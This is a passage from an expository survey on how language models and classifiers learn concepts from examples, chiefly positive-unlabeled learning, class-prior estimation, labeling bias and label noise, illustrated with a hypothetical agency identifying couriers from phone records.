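A language model differs because its probabilities must sum to one, so spreading them over all dogs leaves less for each Dalmatian. This is the size principle. But a model that predicts text well may not narrow a concept when a user lists a few examples in a prompt.

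### Do language and vision models narrow a concept?

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*. They gave five language models the number game, and a version with cities in which, for example, Frankfurt and Marseille could stand for Europe, the northern hemisphere or developed countries. Each model saw one to four examples and answered yes or no when asked whether further cases belonged. The researchers checked whether the answers moved towards the smallest concept that fitted the examples as more were added.

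When asked a plain question, the language models mostly did not narrow their answers to the smallest concept that fit the examples. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. Not every model made this error, since GPT-3.5 accepted only 4%. GPT-4o moved slightly towards the smallest concept when given three or four examples.

Once the prompt listed the properties of every number involved, such as "even" or "a power of 2", GPT-4o narrowed the concept much as people do. It could already identify these properties almost perfectly when asked directly. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning also helped. Evidently, a model can identify the features that separate two concepts and still not use them unless prompted.

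Bazigaran and Sohn found a different pattern in o1-mini, an OpenAI model built to reason before answering. Given a single number, it hardly went beyond that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers or multiples. With four examples, it matched the standard Bayesian model about as well as people did. Its answers most resembled those of a learner that ignores priors and picks whichever hypothesis makes the examples most probable. If the hypotheses include each number on its own, such a learner accepts only the number it was shown when given a single example. o1-mini therefore started too narrow and widened with more examples, unlike Xu and Tenenbaum's adults, who started broad and narrowed. Both studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no such test of the models in use at the end of 2026.

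One possible reason for weak narrowing is that language models seem to apply the same weighting of features to any list of examples instead of searching through hypotheses. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models lists of four words from a common category, such as sports. They could predict well how the list changed a model's internal representation of the last word by averaging the representations of the four words, then stretching the average along certain directions, such as the one that separates food from tools. The same stretching worked for categories they had not used to fit it, so the models seem to have learned in advance which features usually matter.

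The study always used four words, so it did not test whether generalization narrows with more examples. But an average does not show how many items went into it. Three nearly identical Dalmatians have nearly the same average as one, so unless another part of the network tracks the number of examples, the network would lose the coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

Repeating a statement during training can even make a model apply it less selectively. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, trained a small language model on children's stories that mentioned invented groups, including "pezzdens", who are fast. Repeating the bare statement made the model worse at adjusting to contexts in which a pezzden would not be fast. A mixture that included individual cases, exceptions and explanations worked better. The study concerns the traits a model attributes to a category's members rather than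 which things it counts as members, but here too, repeating a positive statement did not teach the model its limits.

For models that take images, the closest evidence is the study by Tür and colleagues, who always showed a single example. They gave made-up names to 90 objects and altered each picture in up to 20 increasing steps. Five models and 30 people rated from 1 to 7 whether the original and the altered version could share the name. Missing parts and changed shapes lowered both groups' ratings more than changes in colour did. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had dropped below 3, while most models' averages were still between 4 and 6.

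Some of that gap may come from a general tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. No one has tested whether two more pictures of the same object would make these models stricter.

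## What do unlabeled examples add, and what must be assumed?

A learner that has only pictures of Dalmatians labeled "fep" cannot tell whether its rule for the word also accepts a handful of other animals or millions. It can estimate the share of animals the rule accepts by applying the rule to a random, unlabeled sample, but it still cannot tell which of the accepted animals are really feps.

The count is useful because every population is a mixture of members and non-members. For any set of cases S,

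F(S) = π H(S) + (1 − π) G(S)

where F(S) is the share of the whole population that lies in S, H(S) is the share of members that do, and G(S) is the share of non-members that do. If S is the set of cases that a rule accepts, H(S) is the recall r and G(S) is the false-positive rate f. The share of the population that the rule accepts, A, is then the denominator of the precision formula:

A = πr + (1 − π)f

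The last term is the boundary spread, so it equals A − πr. The agency can read A off the national phone records. It can estimate r from the held-back couriers, as long as the known couriers are a random sample of all couriers. It still needs π. If a defector reveals that the organisation has 1,000 couriers, the agency can calculate that the rule accepting 3,000 people has a boundary spread of 0.3% − 0.1% = 0.2%, without identifying any non-couriers.

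Even without knowing π, the agency can compare two rules that have the same recall. The one that accepts fewer people has the smaller boundary spread.

### Accept the positives and little else

This comparison suggests choosing, from the hypotheses that accept every positive example, one that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002) analysed this rule in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* while studying how to find the documents on one topic in a large mixed collection.

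Suppose the target concept is among the hypotheses. Since the learner could have chosen the target, the hypothesis it chooses accepts no more of the unlabeled sample than the target would. If the sample is large, that hypothesis accepts at most about the target's share π of the population, so its false positives cannot outnumber the members it misses. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) spells out this step. Enough positive examples keep the missed members few, and therefore the false positives too.

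The resulting guarantee covers every class with finite VC dimension d. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have on the order of

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

positive examples and as many unlabeled ones. The learner does not need to know π.

Half-planes, which no learner can learn from positive examples alone, are therefore learnable when unlabeled examples are added. In the example of the circle of a million points, if half the population is on the one point that the target excludes, about 50 of 100 unlabeled cases fall on that point. A half-plane that accepts the point accepts all 50, so the learner excludes it, along with the stretch of circle around it up to the nearest positive example on each side. With 100 positive examples, that stretch contains about 2% of the members on average, so the learner misclassifies roughly 1% of the population.

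The same idea works when members and non-members overlap. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) fix the recall in advance, say at 90%, and look for the rule that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases. They prove that this rule also has the lowest false-positive rate possible at that recall. Many methods that use only positive examples accept the regions where those examples are densest, which Blanchard and colleagues show is the best choice only if non-members are spread evenly over the members' region. Using unlabeled cases removes the need for that assumption, but the lowest possible false-positive rate may still be too high. For example, with only travel and call records, every rule that finds 90% of the couriers also accepts about 90% of the journalists.

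A popular alternative is to search the unlabeled data for cases that are almost certainly negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), describes a version that uses "spies". The agency would hide 20 known couriers among the unlabeled phone users, train a classifier to tell the other 80 from everyone else, and treat anyone who scored below all the spies as a negative. It would then train a second classifier on the couriers and these negatives. Journalists score the same as the spies, so none would be treated as negatives, and the second classifier would have no examples to learn to reject them from.

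### From the chance of a label to the chance of membership

Another approach estimates the probability that each person is a courier. The agency first trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a person is on its list of known couriers, treating everyone else as a negative. Because 900 couriers are not on the list, the classifier's output is not the probability the agency needs, but Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a way to convert it.

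To be on the list, a person must be a courier and the agency must have discovered it. For a person with features x,

P(labeled | x) = P(member | x) × P(labeled | member, x)

The second factor is the labeling propensity. Elkan and Noto assume that it is the same constant c for every member, whatever the member's features. This is the "selected completely at random" assumption, or SCAR, and it would fail if, for example, investigators found careless couriers first. Under SCAR,

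P(labeled | x) = c · P(member | x)

so dividing the classifier's score by c gives the probability of membership.

The agency knows 100 of the 1,000 couriers, so c = 0.1. A score of 0.05 then means a 0.05/0.1 = 50% chance of being a courier. Nobody's true score can exceed 0.1, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject everyone. The correct cut-off is 0.05. If the agency knew 200 of the couriers, c would be 0.2 and the same score would mean only a 25% chance. Changing c moves the correct cut-off without changing the order in which the classifier ranks people.

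The 50% applies to a random person with those features. If that person is not on the list, the chance is 47%. Elkan and Noto use this second probability to train a new classifier. Each unlabeled case enters the data twice, in this example as a positive with weight 0.47 and as a negative with weight 0.53.

They estimate c by averaging the scores of labeled cases that the classifier did not train on. If only members have these cases' features, P(member | x) is 1 for each case, so each score equals c. In a test on artificial data with a true c of 0.2, the average over 20 labeled points was 0.193.

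This estimate fails badly for the couriers. The classifier has the same information about all 3,000 people who travel and phone like couriers, and 100 of them are on the list, so it scores each person 100/3,000, or 0.033. The average score of the known couriers is therefore also 0.033. If the agency uses this as c and divides each score by it, it concludes that all 3,000 are certainly couriers. Dividing by the true c of 0.1 would give the right answer, one in three. Dividing by c is valid whenever SCAR holds, but estimating c this way also requires that non-members never share the positives' features. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call this assumption unrealistic.

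### Measuring errors without negatives

A developer can also train a classifier directly to make few errors, by estimating its error rate from positive and unlabeled cases. The error is π(1 − r) + (1 − π)f, the missed members plus the boundary spread. The mixture identity says that (1 − π)f = A − πr, and substituting this gives the formula that du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, use:

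error = 2π(1 − r) + A − π

The positive examples supply r and the unlabeled ones supply A. If π is correct and SCAR holds, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples equals the true value.

The table shows what the agency would calculate from the same records with two different values of π.

| Rule | Estimated error with π = 0.1% | Estimated error with π = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
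| Accept nobody | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Accept the 3,000 who travel and phone like couriers | 0.2% | 0% |
| Accept everyone | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With π set to 0.1%, the learner accepts nobody, because each of the 3,000 is more likely to be a journalist than a courier. It accepts all of them when π is 0.3%, and appears to make no errors. The switch comes at π = 0.15%, so the value the developer enters for π determines whether the boundary includes these ambiguous neighbours.

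Du Plessis and colleagues calculate the effect of setting π incorrectly. If the developer sets π below half its true value, the estimated error falls as the learner rejects more members, so training encourages it to reject them. Overestimates do little harm when most of the population belongs to the concept. Setting π to 95% when the true value is 90% has the same effect as training an ordinary classifier for a population with 91% members. For rare concepts, however, the error in π is amplified. Setting π to 0.3% when the true value is 0.1% has the same effect as training for a population with about 0.5% members.

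Neural networks need a smooth penalty in place of a count of errors, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Du Plessis and colleagues found that some common penalties don't work in their formula. In one test, a classifier had to recognise handwritten zeros in a population that was 90% zeros and 10% sevens. With the hinge penalty, it classified every image as a zero, so its error was about 10%. With a penalty whose values for "yes" and "no" always add up to the same amount, the error was 1.8%.

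A later version of the formula is unbiased for any of the usual penalties:

estimated penalty = π·P⁺ + (U⁻ − π·P⁻)

P⁺ is the average penalty on the positive examples when "yes" counts as the right answer, and P⁻ is the average penalty on the same examples when "no" does. U⁻ is the average penalty on the unlabeled cases when "no" counts as the right answer, so it wrongly penalizes the network for accepting members hidden in the unlabeled data. Subtracting π·P⁻ corrects for this, and the bracket is then an estimate of the penalty on non-members alone.

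### When the estimated penalty falls below zero

The bracket can be negative, even though the true penalty on non-members cannot. Suppose members make up 40% of the population, and a flexible network memorises its training data, outputting "yes" for every labeled positive and "no" for every unlabeled case. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, P⁺ and U⁻ are both 0 and P⁻ is 1. The estimated penalty is then −0.4, lower than a perfect classifier's true penalty of 0. If the network outputs "no" for every case it has not memorised, it will miss all the members among new cases and be wrong 40% of the time.

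Logarithmic penalties make this worse. If the network gives each labeled positive a 99.9999% probability of "yes", then P⁻ is −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8, and the bracket can fall to −5.5. The bracket has no lower limit, so the network can keep reducing the estimate by becoming more confident about the same few examples.

Kiryo and colleagues replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative:

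estimated penalty = π·P⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − π·P⁻)

Their training procedure works through the data in small batches. When the bracketed term for a batch falls below zero, the procedure adjusts the weights to raise it again, which undoes some of the memorising. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks rapidly as the samples grow.

The first test was telling even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the unbiased formula, the estimated penalty fell below zero during training while performance on new images got worse. The non-negative version avoided this and ended with the lowest penalty on new images, ahead of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 real negatives. On four larger tasks, the non-negative version used 1,000 positives plus unlabeled data. It did better on three than ordinary training with 1,000 positives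 and roughly 250 to 560 negatives, and about equally well on the fourth.

Both formulas remain standard. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2025) include them among the main methods they compare in *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives*, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative formula to populations in which one class is much larger than the other.

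The repair prevents memorising but does not estimate π, which Kiryo and colleagues supplied to the network. In their tasks, members made up 40% to 50% of the population. When they deliberately supplied values of π up to 20% too high or too low, the low values did more harm, and on one set of photographs the value 20% too high worked best. They suggest that a higher π makes the zero limit apply more often and so gives more protection against memorising. The agency's value for π may be wrong by far more than 20%.

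### Three countries with the same records

Three hypothetical countries each have a million phone users, of whom 3,000 travel and phone like couriers. In each country, the agency has a list of 100 known couriers, drawn at random from all the couriers there.

| Country | Couriers | Others with the same records | Class prior π | Share of couriers on the list, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
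| B | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| C | 200 | 2,800 | 0.02% | 50% |

SCAR holds in all three countries, and their travel and call records are the same. Any method that estimates π from these records must therefore give the same answer for all three, and it can be right about at most one. The data fit every prior up to 0.3% that implies at least 100 couriers. More data of the same kind would not help, since the agency already has the whole country's records.

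The problem is that the non-members contain a hidden copy of the members. In country B, 2,000 of the 999,000 non-couriers have records distributed exactly like the couriers' records. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the general result. If such a copy makes up a share β of the non-members, the largest prior that fits the data is

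π + (1 − π)β

and every smaller one fits too. For country B, β is 2,000/999,000 and the formula gives 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3%. The developer can recover π only if β is zero. This condition is called irreducibility: the distribution of non-members must not be a mixture that contains the distribution of members.

Irreducibility is weaker than requiring the two groups to be entirely distinct, because non-members may resemble many of the members as long as some kind of member has practically no lookalikes among non-members. Suppose 50 phone users follow a route that only couriers take, and five of them are on the agency's list. Then the agency knows 10% of the couriers on that route. Under SCAR it also knows about 10% of all couriers, so with 100 on its list, it can estimate a total of about 1,000. Researchers call a group like these 50 users an anchor set.

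But someone has to know that only couriers take the route. If 25 of the 50 were smugglers, the five known couriers would be 20% of the 25 couriers there, and the implied total would be 500. As Yao and colleagues point out, irreducibility is hard to check because the developer has no sample of non-members. The developer therefore needs knowledge from outside the data, such as an investigation of everyone on the route.

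### An upper limit on the class prior

Estimating π from positive and unlabeled data is known as mixture proportion estimation. Without irreducibility it can still give an upper limit. The members in any set S are part of the population in S, so F(S) is at least πH(S), and therefore

π ≤ F(S) / H(S)

For the set of people who travel and phone like couriers, F(S) is 0.3% and H(S) is 100%, so π is at most 0.3%. The smallest ratio F(S)/H(S) over all sets gives the best upper limit on π. According to Yao and colleagues, the popular estimators that make no assumption about the shape of the distributions all estimate this limit, directly or indirectly. The limit equals π if irreducibility holds. Otherwise, a developer who treats the limit as an estimate of π will set π too high, and the learner will accept too many ambiguous neighbours.

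Using the limit as the estimate is a convention. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes it as preferring the prior that makes the two groups as different as possible. For country B, this means assuming that the journalists are couriers.

Yao and colleagues propose a correction that moves a small part of the non-members into the positive group before estimating. In their illustration, the true share is 0.5, the usual estimators return 0.7, and the correction gives a figure close to 0.5. However, a population with a true share of 0.7 could produce exactly the same data, and the corrected figure would then be wrong.

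A better feature can lower the limit. If the agency adds the register of press cards, and all 2,000 journalists are on it, only 1,000 people travel and phone like couriers and hold no card. If no courier holds a card either, the limit falls to 0.1%, the true value. None of the 100 known couriers holds a card, which implies with 95% confidence that at least 97% of all couriers have no card. The agency can therefore be fairly sure that π is no higher than about 0.103%.

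Searching many sets for the lowest ratio can produce a supposed limit that is below the true π. For example, if several of the known couriers happen to come from one small town, the ratio for that town will be misleadingly low. Blanchard and colleagues provide a confidence limit that holds for any distribution. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that even with irreducibility, the estimate may approach π arbitrarily slowly as the samples grow, because the members without lookalikes may be extremely rare. An anchor set makes faster convergence possible.

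An upper limit on the number of couriers can show that a rule accepts too many people. If there are at most 3,000 couriers, a rule that accepts 10,000 people is wrong about at least 7,000 of them. The limit can't show that a rule is precise, because as far as we can tell from the records, the 100 couriers already on the list may be the only ones.

### How many examples are enough?

Liu and colleagues show how many examples are sufficient under favourable conditions. Mansouri and Ben-David prove how many are necessary, and extend the analysis to less favourable settings. The table gives the numbers needed, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is how much worse the learner may be than the best hypothesis, and d is the VC dimension. In the second and third rows, w measures how badly the positive examples under-represent some members. For example, w = 0.1 means that some group of members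 appears at a tenth of its proper rate.

| Setting | Positive examples | Unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect hypothesis exists; SCAR holds | d/ε | d/ε is enough |
| A perfect hypothesis exists; some kinds of member are under-represented | d/(wε) | d/ε is enough |
| A perfect hypothesis exists; positives come from a different population | d/(w²ε) is enough | Can grow exponentially with the number of features |
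| No perfect hypothesis; SCAR holds; π is known | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| No perfect hypothesis; SCAR holds; π is unknown | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In the most favourable setting, some classes can be learned without unlabeled examples. One is the botanist's temperature ranges, for which 74 positive examples were enough. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that for half-planes, and every other class whose intersections have infinite VC dimension, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε unlabeled examples, however many positive examples it has.

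With few unlabeled cases, a learner can therefore overlook a small group of non-members. Suppose the agency has the register of press cards, so that a perfect rule exists, but besides its list it has records for only 500 random phone users. On average one of the 500 is a journalist, and there is a 37% chance that none is. If none is, the rule that rejects cardholders and the rule that ignores the register accept the same unlabeled people. The learner then cannot choose between them by accepting as few people as possible, and the rule that ignores the register would accept 2,000 journalists. With 5,000 phone users, the chance of sampling no journalists is less than 1 in 20,000.

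If no hypothesis is perfect and π is known, the number of positive and unlabeled examples needed scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For ε = 1%, the learner needs 100 times as many of each. It must compare hypotheses that all make mistakes, and halving the uncertainty in an estimated error rate takes four times as many examples.

If π is unknown as well, even unlimited data may leave the learner far from the best hypothesis. Mansouri and Ben-David show this with a population in which everyone has the same features. Either 10% or 90% are members, and the positive and unlabeled examples look the same in both cases. Whether the learner accepts everyone or rejects everyone, it will be wrong about 90% of the population in one of the two cases, where the opposite choice would be wrong about only 10%.

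In general, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is the error of the best hypothesis multiplied by the ratio of the larger group to the smaller. If members make up half the population, the ratio is 1, so the learner can match the best hypothesis. For the couriers, the ratio is 999. The agency's best rule on travel and call records is to accept nobody, which misclassifies only the couriers, 0.1% of phone users. Multiplying that error by 999 gives 99.9%, the same error as a rule that accepts everyone in the country.

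## What happens when the known positives are untypical or some are wrong?

The calculations so far have mostly treated the agency's 100 known couriers as a random sample of all couriers (the SCAR assumption), with no mistakes among them. Real lists often violate both conditions. A medical file contains a diagnosis only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends on how severe the symptoms were and on the patient's social and economic position (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018, *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*). *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* gives the example of sophisticated fake accounts on social media, which go unnoticed. SCAR ignores these differences, yet *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used assumption about how positives get their labels.

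### Easy to catch

SCAR treats the labeling propensity as the same for every member. If it varies with a member's features x, call it e(x), so that

P(labeled | x) = e(x) · P(member | x)

Suppose the police check papers at official border crossings, so they mostly catch couriers who use those crossings. The agency can tell from its records which of the 3,000 people who travel and phone like couriers use those crossings and which don't.

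| | Official crossings | Back roads |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 200 | 800 |
| Journalists | 1,400 | 600 |
| Known couriers | 90 | 10 |
| Labeling propensity | 45% | 1.25% |
| Share of the group on the list | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Chance of being a courier, assuming SCAR | 56% | 7% |
| True chance of being a courier | 12.5% | 57% |

The agency knows 100 of the 1,000 couriers, so a learner that assumes SCAR divides the share of known couriers in each group by 0.1. It estimates that most people at the official crossings are couriers and few people on the back roads are, when the reverse is true. If it accepts everyone whose estimated chance of being a courier is above 50%, it finds 200 couriers and wrongly accepts 1,400 journalists. Accepting the back-road group instead would find 800 couriers and wrongly accept 600 journalists.

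Testing on known couriers that the agency held back doesn't reveal the mistake. About 90% of them also use the official crossings, so the agency would estimate its recall at 90% when it is really 20%. That error would also inflate its precision estimate from 12.5% to 56%.

The upper limit on the class prior can also fail. If no journalists used the official crossings, that group would have 200 members and include 90% of the known couriers. Dividing 200 by 0.9 gives an upper limit of 222 couriers, but the country has 1,000.

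An untypical list does much less damage when some hypothesis separates members from non-members perfectly. A learner that looks for a rule accepting every example needs each kind of member to appear on the list, but the proportions matter little. Back-road couriers are 80% of all couriers but 10% of the list, so they appear at an eighth of their proper rate. The learner therefore needs roughly eight times as many positive examples, by Mansouri and Ben-David's result for under-represented members.

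### Two unknowns and one measurement

The agency can measure only the product of e(x) and the chance of membership. On the back roads that product is 0.7%. It could come from a group that is 57% couriers, of whom the police have caught 1.25%, or from a group that is 7% couriers, of whom they have caught 10%. It would also be 0.7% if the ten known couriers were the only ones there.

Knowing the class prior does not resolve this. Suppose the country has 1,000 couriers, but 900 use the official crossings and 100 use the back roads. The agency's records would be the same as before, but the police would have caught 10% of each group, so SCAR would hold and the learner's answers of 56% and 7% would be correct.

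Some developers know the propensity because they know how the labels arose. For example, a hospital may have a protocol for which patients to test. Bekker and colleagues show how to use such knowledge. The propensity on the back roads is 0.0125, so each known courier there represents 1/0.0125 = 80 couriers, of whom 79 are hidden among the unlabeled people. The learner therefore counts each of the ten known couriers as 80 positives and subtracts 79 from the negatives. This gives 800 couriers and leaves 600 of the 1,390 unlabeled people on the back roads as negatives, which is the number of journalists.

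The estimate is unbiased but sensitive to small changes and errors. One more arrest on the back roads would add 80 couriers to the estimated total. If the agency set the propensity there at half its true value, it would estimate 1,600 couriers on the back roads, where there are only 1,400 people.

When nobody knows the propensity, the developer has to restrict what it can depend on. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) assumes that the propensity depends only on certain known features. This is reasonable if, say, the people who chose the examples could not see the other features. If the only such feature is the type of crossing, SCAR holds within each of the two types, and the agency can estimate a separate c for each.

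It still needs an anchor set in each group. For a learner that looks for commercial web pages, Bekker and Davis suggest pages with a "buy" button. For the couriers, it might be the visitors to a safe house that only couriers use. If 80 of these visitors use the back roads and one of the 80 is on the list, the estimated propensity for back-road couriers is 1.25%. If two were on the list, the estimate would double to 2.5%, and the estimated number of back-road couriers would fall from 800 to 400.

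Splitting the data this way soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features already make 1,024 groups. Bekker and Davis instead alternate between training two models, one that predicts membership and one that predicts which members have labels. Each uses the other's latest predictions. Without a correction, training can end with the models predicting that every member is already labelled, which fits the data perfectly. The procedure avoids this by lowering the estimated propensities slightly in each round. It then counts more people as members, so it tends to draw a wider boundary where the data are ambiguous.

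They first tested the method on 11 data sets with randomly chosen labels. Its estimates of the class prior were off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the closest competitor and 27 for the method of Elkan and Noto. They also report that classifiers got worse when training wrongly assumed SCAR.

*PULSNAR* instead sorts the labeled positives into clusters, such as patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and estimates separately how many unlabeled members belong to each. This corrects for a list with the types in the wrong proportions, as long as every type is on the list. But within each cluster, it looks for the largest number of members that fits the data, so it would still count the journalists as couriers.

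### Using a second population

Known positives can go out of date. Spammers, for example, change their messages to get past filters, while ordinary mail changes slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, show that a learner can still learn to recognize current positives when the known ones look nothing like them. It needs unlabeled examples from both periods and the class prior for each, and the distribution of non-members must stay the same.

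Their method has two steps. The learner first compares last year's known spam with last year's unlabeled mail and estimates how likely each old message is to be legitimate. Weighted by those probabilities, the old mail serves as a sample of legitimate messages. The learner then compares this sample with the current mail, and whatever the old legitimate messages do not account for is probably spam. (Hammoudeh and Lowd also propose a version that does both steps at once.)

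The method depends on the assumption that non-members have not changed since last year. If journalists started using a new messaging app this year, they would not resemble last year's non-couriers, and the learner would tend to treat them as couriers. If members and non-members can both change without limit, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions. The basic method also needs last year's known positives to be typical of last year's members, so it would not correct the agency's bias towards people caught at official crossings.

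### Can a developer test for SCAR?

Under SCAR, the labeled members have the same distribution of features as all members. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give a statistical test of whether this holds. The test assumes that the class prior is known, at least approximately.

The test first estimates which cases are members. It trains a classifier to predict which cases are labeled, then adds the highest-scoring unlabeled cases to the labeled ones until the set is as large as the class prior implies. Next, it assigns artificial labels at random within this set 300 times, each time measuring how much the labeled cases differ from the whole set. If the difference is larger for the real labels than for at least 95% of the artificial ones, the test rejects SCAR.

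Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference on seven real data sets. The one they recommend compares the distribution of each feature in turn, and it kept false alarms within the intended 5% on all seven. Its ability to detect bias varied widely across the data sets. When the chance of a label depended mildly on a single feature, it detected the bias in 24% of trials on one breast cancer data set and in every trial on a banknote data set. When the dependence was stronger, it detected the bias in 57% to 100% of trials, depending on the data set.

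The proof that false alarms are rare assumes that the first step finds exactly the true members, and look-alikes can break that assumption. Suppose the agency's list were random, with 20 couriers from the official crossings and 80 from the back roads. People on the back roads would have the highest scores, so the test would add 900 more of them to its set, including many journalists. The set would contain 980 people from the back roads and 20 from the official crossings. A random 100 from that set would include about two who use the official crossings. The agency's list has 20, so the test would reject SCAR even though it holds. The test would also reject SCAR if the list were biased, so the result would not tell the agency whether its list was random.

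*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) gives a test of SCAR that doesn't require knowing the class prior. The test builds several candidate sets of members, each with a different limit on the expected share of non-members. It checks SCAR on each set and applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each check as the number of checks grows. With five sets, for example, the test rejects SCAR at the 5% level overall only if the result for at least one set is significant at the 1% level.

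He and colleagues prove that the candidate sets stay within their limits and that the combined test is valid. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the test reliably distinguished random labeling from labeling that depended on the features, and it made the classifiers trained afterwards more robust. The couriers remain a hard case because the agency can't use its records to pick out a large set made up mostly of couriers; even on the back roads, 43% of the people are journalists.

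### Errors that fall evenly

A list can also contain people who don't belong on it. Researchers call wrong labels label noise, and the simplest kind is uniform within each class. Every member has the same chance a of carrying the label "non-member", and every non-member has the same chance b of carrying the label "member". If p(x) is the true chance of membership, then

P(labeled "member" | x) = b + (1 − a − b) · p(x)

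As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the right-hand side rises whenever p(x) rises, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of cases. It does move the correct cut-off from 50% to (1 + b − a)/2, unless the two error rates are equal.

Treating unlabeled people as negatives mislabels some positives but no negatives. Under SCAR with 100 of 1,000 couriers known, a is 0.9 and b is 0, so the formula gives a cut-off of 0.05, the same as dividing by c. For the general case, where labels can be wrong in both directions, *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to correct the training penalty when the error rates are known. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) showed that a learner that only has to rank cases does not need to know the rates.

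Neural networks could in principle lose this advantage, because they are flexible enough to memorise wrong labels. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that ordinary networks could learn completely random labels for every training image in a standard collection of small photographs. But *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found that networks first learn the simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later. A developer who stops training early can therefore get a network that has learned mostly from the correct labels.

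With enough data, networks can tolerate many random errors. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labeled copies of each correctly labeled handwritten digit, and a network still recognized more than 90% of new digits. The arithmetic helps explain this result. The 100 random labels include about 10 for each of the ten digits, and the original label gives the correct digit one more. This margin of 11 to 10 is small, but on average it favors the correct digit across tens of thousands of images.

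### Ten journalists on the list

Errors that depend on the features are more harmful, because they make b larger for some non-members than for others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. The formula above still holds for each case separately, but a case with a high b can rank above one that is more likely to be a member.

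Suppose that 10 of the agency's 100 "known couriers" are actually journalists, and the other 90 are a random sample of couriers. The agency could separate the two groups perfectly, because it has the register of press cards, which lists every journalist and no courier. If the ten errors were instead phone users picked at random from all 999,000 non-couriers, nearly all of them would be people who stay at home.

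A learner that must accept every example does badly in both cases. With the journalists on the list, it can no longer reject press-card holders, so it accepts all 3,000 people who travel and phone like couriers. Scattered errors, such as the random phone users, are worse for this learner because it may have to accept the whole country to include them.

Most practical learners tolerate some misfit and score each person by the share of similar people who are on the list. If ten of 2,000 journalists are listed by mistake, that share is 0.5%. The agency believes it knows a tenth of all couriers, so it divides by 0.1 and gives each journalist a 5% chance of being a courier. If the same ten errors were spread over 999,000 people, each person's chance would be 0.01%, about 500 times lower. Real couriers get a 90% chance in both cases.

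With a cut-off of 50%, the learner still rejects the journalists. If the agency watched everyone with a chance above 3%, it would watch all 2,000 of them, whereas the scattered errors would add almost nobody. More concentrated errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose all ten were war correspondents who regularly visit one border town, and only 100 people fit that description. Then 10% of that group would be on the list, compared with 9% of actual couriers, so the learner would rate the correspondents as more likely to be couriers than the couriers themselves.

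### Plausible mistakes in recent experiments

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, compared different kinds of errors at the same overall rate. One of their ten data sets is a network of 41,551 history books in 12 categories. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini categorize the books, and it got 32% wrong, mostly in understandable ways. For example, it put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". They then made other versions of the data with the same number of errors, placed by simple formulas, and trained the same kind of model on each version.

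| Labels used for training | Accuracy on history books | Accuracy on photography products |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 83.2% | 73.3% |
| Uniform errors | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| Errors placed by similarity of features | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| Each category confused with one fixed other | 78.8% | 66.1% |
| The language model's own errors | 66.5% | 59.3% |

The error rate for the photography products was 36%. On the history books, uniform errors lowered the network's performance by less than one percentage point, while the language model's errors lowered it by nearly 17. The gap was smaller on some other data sets, and on one set of 191 linked web pages the language model's errors did no more harm than uniform ones.

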